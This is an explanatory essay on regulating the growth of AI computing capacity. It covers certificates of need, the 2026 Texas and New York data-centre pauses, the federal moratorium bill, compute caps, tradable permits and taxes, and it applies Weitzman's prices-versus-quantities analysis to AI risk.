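In many American states a utility can't build a power station or a major power line until the state commission grants a certificate of public convenience and necessity, often called a certificate of need. Louisiana regulators made this kind of decision when they approved Entergy's gas-fired stations for Meta. Suppose a utility has 5,200 MW of power stations, expects peak demand of 5,000 MW and wants a 15% reserve. It needs 5,750 MW, so it applies to build another 550 MW. At the hearing, consumer advocates can argue that demand will grow more slowly, or that paying factories to use less power at the peak would be cheaper.

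A version for large clusters of AI chips would need a size threshold and a rule on whether the owner or the lab that rents the chips must apply. Deciding what counts as need would be much harder. A utility is the only supplier in its territory, so the commission can compare one forecast with one set of power stations, but labs compete for the same customers. If the market needs 20 GW of new capacity and each of six labs sincerely expects to win a third of it, they will apply for 40 GW in total, and the commission would have to choose which labs may grow.

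A commission for compute could ask for signed contracts as proof of need. Federal regulators do this for gas pipelines, but in 2021 an appeals court threw out the certificate for the Spire STL pipeline near St Louis because the regulators had relied on a single contract with the pipeline's own affiliate. The commission would face the same problem, because cloud owners hold stakes in labs that sign contracts with them.

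Permits for new computing capacity would probably have some of the same problems as hospital permits. New York began requiring certificates for new hospital capacity in 1964, and most states followed. The economists David Salkever and Thomas Bice found in 1976 that the rules had not reduced total hospital investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but bought more equipment. Existing hospitals could also oppose new rivals at the hearings, and a large lab would presumably do the same.

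A commission could stop assessing need and instead assess whether the applicant can protect its models from theft, will admit outside evaluators and has paid for its grid connection. The certificate would then be a licence with delivery obligations, and any limit on total compute would be incidental.

### The two Texas pauses

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting for grid connections. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded the same day by pausing its first group study of large customers and halting connection approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that this order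 had no fixed end date.

ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling 474 GW, over five times the Texas grid's record peak demand. In September ERCOT put 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW from the study.

A pause may help officials learn which projects are genuine, because developers have a much better reason to answer questions when their connections depend on it. During the pause in Texas, 93% of the 465 projects that ERCOT questioned replied, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. By contrast, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey about their plans, though the two questionnaires probably differed. Jeffrey Depp, a free-market critic of moratoria, argues that a freeze does not help officials identify genuine projects.

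The environmental agency began issuing permits again on 16 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase. The agency said ERCOT had completed its audit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, but the National Law Review found that ERCOT had only finished collecting information on community impacts. As of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

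Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes an environmental policy analyst who thinks a governor can largely impose one without the legislature. Ending the industry's tax breaks would need the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. Hinojosa has also said she doubts she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

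Estimates of the effect differ widely. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an August forecast by the energy research firm BNEF that projects could face costs of up to $15 billion. The consultancy Rystad Energy looked at Hinojosa's proposed pause in November. Its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that a pause until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the 121 GW the firm expects the country to add from 2027 to 2030. If the pause lasted another year, the delay would exceed 10 GW. The two firms studied different pauses, and Rystad had already discounted most speculative projects. It also found that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 was already under construction, so a permit freeze wouldn't affect it.

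### Other states and Congress

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres in July. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) puts the threshold at 50 MW and counts fourteen state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centres. Most enacted restrictions are local, and American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that hundreds of municipalities have banned data centre development. New Mexico's incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has promised an executive order on her first day, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that the state's lawmakers are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months.

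| Place | What the pause covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, grid | Connections for data centres of 75 MW or more | Apparently still in force |
| Texas, environmental permits | All data centres | Ended in November, with a new pause promised for January |
| New York | New data centres above 50 MW | In force since July, for up to a year |
| Maine | New large data centres | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
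| New Mexico | New large data centres | Promised for January |
| United States | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Bill introduced, not passed |

The federal bill goes much further than any state's pause. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 MW built for dense server racks or liquid cooling. Work on half-built sites would have to stop. The bill would also bar "upgrading" existing data centres, but it doesn't define the word. If upgrading includes replacing old chips with better ones, the country's computing capacity would shrink as equipment wore out.

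Sanders's proposed building freeze would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's gains with workers, protect electricity bills and let communities reject a site. Those laws would also have to end the freeze expressly. Sanders is therefore using the freeze to force Congress to regulate AI, and has not proposed a permanent limit on compute.

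Some House Democrats called again for the bill's passage on 17 November, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will lapse in January and need reintroducing. President Trump's administration favours more building, so a new version would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, but Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 senators.

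### Caps on the total or its growth

A moratorium caps computing capacity at its level on the day the moratorium begins. A government could instead allow a fixed total, or limit how fast the total grows. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons why compute is easier to control than other ingredients of AI: large data centres are detectable, suppliers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them, and very few companies make them.

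A regulator that caps computing capacity has to choose what to count. If it counts chips, the cap loosens by itself as labs replace old chips with better ones. A cap on megawatts would loosen too, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. A cap on operations per second avoids both problems, but chips rarely run at their rated speed, so inspectors would have to decide whether to count rated or actual speed.

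A growth limit also fixes the ranking of the labs if they all grow as fast as it allows. With a limit of 20% a year, a lab with a million chips can add 200,000 in the first year, and a lab with 50,000 can add 10,000. The smaller lab stays at one-twentieth of the larger one's size for as long as the rule lasts, however good its models are.

### Tradable permits

If labs can trade their allowances, a small lab with a good use for chips can buy more allowances. Governments already cap industrial pollution this way. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), Marco Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida propose a version for AI. Each large company would get free yearly allowances of power for running its models. It could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding its allowances.

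In their model, a company's AI makes fewer errors as it uses more computing, but each extra unit helps less than the last. If x is the computing it uses, k measures how quickly errors fall and a is the cost per unit, the company picks the x that maximises

**−1/xᵏ − a·x**

which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now suppose a permit for one unit sells for b. Every unit the company uses costs it a, plus the b it could have earned by selling the permit. Its best choice falls to

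**x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))**

With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to 7.07, or by 29%.

The formula does not include the company's own allowance. A company with 10 permits and a company with 5 both use 7.07 units, but the first sells 2.93 permits and ends up better off than without the scheme, while the second buys 2.07 and ends up worse off. The regulator can therefore hand out permits to suit small companies without changing how much any company computes, provided permits have a price.

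That condition is where the proposal is weak. Bornstein and Bedi assume the price, but in a real market it depends on how scarce permits are, and it would fall to zero if the government issued more than companies wanted. Their rule for handing out permits makes this scarcity doubtful:

**allowance = computing used × benchmark power per unit × adjustment factor**

If a company as efficient as the benchmark does 10% more computing, it needs 10% more permits, and it receives them once its allocation is adjusted. The rule therefore rewards companies for using less power per operation but hardly limits the number of operations. This problem does not arise in the proof, which treats each allocation as fixed.

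Bornstein and Bedi also exempt training because they fear that capping it would damage research. This fits their aims of lower emissions and more room for small companies. The exemption would not help anyone worried about dangerous new models, since training, research and internal work appear to take most of Anthropic's spending on compute.

Trading permits may be undesirable if the danger comes from the largest clusters. Suppose four labs hold permits for 100,000 chips each and the leader buys half of everyone else's. The total is unchanged, but the leader can now run 250,000 chips. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes. Trading makes sense for electricity use, since one data centre's use is a good substitute for another's on the same grid, but ten small clusters are a poor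 substitute for one that is ten times the size.

### Taxes on compute

A tax lets any company build as much as it likes if it pays, so the effect depends heavily on the rate. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their carbon emissions and air pollution. At that rate, a 200 MW data centre running constantly would pay $91 million a year, about 7% of the yearly depreciation on its $6.5 billion of equipment. That might pay for the pollution, but it would not slow a lab that was short of chips.

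A tax on chips could reduce how much compute labs buy without reducing their expected profits. In Tullock's model, six labs competing for a $1 trillion prize spend $833 billion in total. With a 25% tax, they still spend $833 billion, but $667 billion buys compute and $167 billion goes to the government. Each lab's expected profit stays at $28 billion because its rivals also buy less compute. This result depends on the model's doubtful assumption of a fixed prize, but it suggests that labs could bear a tax that applies to all of them more easily than they claim.

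Other proposals would tax what AI produces. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing tokens, objects that a tax on computing operations would halve if a better method produced the same text with half as many operations, even though the text would replace just as much human work. That is a good objection if the tax is meant to raise money from automation. If the tax is meant to reduce demand for chips and power, a lab that finds the better method has done what the government wanted and should pay less.

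### When a cap beats a tax

If the government knew exactly what compute was worth to the labs, it could reach the same total with a cap or a tax. It doesn't know, so a cap that fixes the amount leaves the cost uncertain, and a tax that fixes the cost of each extra unit leaves the amount uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 how to determine which uncertainty is worse.

Suppose the government expects that if labs build 20 GW of new capacity a year, one more gigawatt would be worth $10 billion to them and do $10 billion of harm to others. It can cap building at 20 GW a year or tax it at $10 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt built lowers the value of the next by $1 billion. But the government has misjudged demand, and the true value is equally likely to be $5 billion higher or lower than it expected. Under the cap, labs build 20 GW either way, while under the tax they build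 25 GW if the value is higher and 15 GW if it is lower.

The table compares each result with what the government would have chosen had it known the true value.

| Harm from one more gigawatt | Average loss under the cap ($ billion) | Average loss under the tax ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10 billion | 12.5 | 0 |
| Rises by $1 billion with each gigawatt | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Rises by $2 billion with each gigawatt | 4.2 | 16.7 |

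When the harm per gigawatt is constant, the tax makes labs pay exactly for the damage they do, so they build more in the years when compute is worth more. When the harm climbs steeply, 25 GW is far worse than 20 GW, and a tax that lets labs build the extra 5 GW is a costly mistake. Weitzman's general result is

**average advantage of the tax = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)**

where σ² measures how uncertain the government is about the value of compute, v is how fast that value falls as labs build more, and h is how fast the harm rises. A cap is better when h is greater than v, so that a small excess does great harm.

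Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, points out that uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula. Not knowing how dangerous AI is favours neither a tax nor a cap, as long as the government's errors about harm and about value are unrelated. In AI, they may well be related. A breakthrough could make an extra gigawatt both more profitable and more dangerous, and under a tax the labs would then build most in the most dangerous years, which is another reason to prefer a cap.

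The government can also combine the tools by raising the tax rate as total capacity grows. In the last row of the table, a rate that started at zero at 15 GW and rose by $2 billion per gigawatt would lead labs to build 21.7 GW or 18.3 GW, the same amounts the government would have chosen.

### Two views of the danger

People who think the harms of AI data centres grow gradually, through higher electricity prices, pollution or ordinary misuse, should usually prefer a tax to a cap. In climate policy, the best-known case, Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* found that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the net benefit of a fixed quantity. These gases stay in the air so long that one year's emissions barely change the total, and each extra tonne does about as much harm as the one before. This reasoning applies less well to compute, because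 investment has roughly doubled in a year and chips last only a few years, so one year's building can change the total a great deal.

Others fear that enough compute will produce a system that nobody can control. The case for a cap on these grounds depends on knowing roughly where the danger starts. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If experts are sure that the trigger lies between 20 GW and 22 GW, each gigawatt in that range adds $500 billion of expected harm, and the government should cap building at 20 GW. If the trigger could equally be anywhere in the next 100 GW, each gigawatt adds one percentage point of risk, or $10 billion of expected harm. This matches the first row of the table, where a tax works better than a cap.

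If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the same spread of uncertainty makes each gigawatt cost $1 trillion. Either the right tax or the right cap would then stop all building. Someone who believes this disagrees with the rest of the industry about the size of the danger, and Weitzman's argument can't resolve that disagreement.

National governments may also choose differently from a world government. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that each jurisdiction does best by applying the original rule to its own harm and costs, if their uncertainties are independent. Suppose harm to the world rises by $2 billion with each gigawatt, and a country suffers 40% of it. The country's own harm rises by $0.8 billion, below the $1 billion at which a cap and a tax work equally well, so it chooses a tax even though the world would be better off with a cap.

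### Calls to slow the frontier

Several heads of AI companies have said they would accept a slower pace if others did too. Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts" was needed. This condition would be expected in a race between labs, since a lab that slows down alone loses ground.

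An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" took up the cause in July 2026, and in September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps limits spending. A lab could pause a training run and use the same chips to serve customers. Anthropic's large commitments to buy and lease compute are therefore compatible with a slower frontier if most of the capacity goes to customers, though outsiders can only estimate the split.

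A rule aimed at the frontier would apply to training runs. Another Democratic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would halt training and modification of every system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile account, reports that the proposal had received no hearing by early November. Such a rule would not limit how many data centres a company could build, but it would give the company less reason to build them.

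### Relocation, better algorithms and incumbents

Depp's main objection to moratoria is that demand for computing persists and the data centre is built elsewhere. That is a success for a town worried about its wells or about noise, but it does nothing to address the risk from dangerous models, because a model trained in another country is just as dangerous. The federal bill tries to deal with this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, a power that states don't have over their neighbours. The ban would put real pressure on other countries while the best chips come from American designers, but it would also give them a strong reason to develop their own.

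Better algorithms weaken any cap on hardware. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a lab with a fixed number of chips can do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much after a year. To cancel this out, the government would have to cut a limit of a million chips to about 350,000 within twelve months, and labs would have good reason to hide their progress. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. They count this as a success for efficiency, but it also means that a cap can speed up the research that undermines it. However, finding better methods takes experiments that use chips, so a tight cap should also slow algorithmic progress, though nobody knows by how much.

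Limits on new computing capacity also enrich the companies that already own some. If a freeze raised the rent on an H100 by 10% from its September level of $3.28 an hour, the owner of a million of them would collect an extra $2.9 billion a year. Depp adds that large companies can afford to wait, lobby or move, while small developers can't. A government can recover much of the windfall by auctioning permits or taxing chips, and it could reserve some permits for newcomers. Free permits based on past use would give the windfall to incumbents.

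Depp also argues that a freeze does nothing to relieve the electricity shortage, because it adds no power stations and makes investors less willing to build them for customers who may never arrive. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that Texas officials warned the pause could affect the state's long-term demand forecast and its assessment of reliability. A short pause with a published end date and clear conditions should deter investors less than one that lasts until a legislature acts.

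Depp would replace freezes with forfeitable deposits, construction milestones and minimum payments. Rystad also expects the cost of reserving grid capacity to matter more in the long run than temporary pauses. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt from January 2027, or up to $300 million for a 200 MW data centre. Like Ohio's tariff, such terms remove speculative projects from the grid queue but do little to restrain a well-funded lab.
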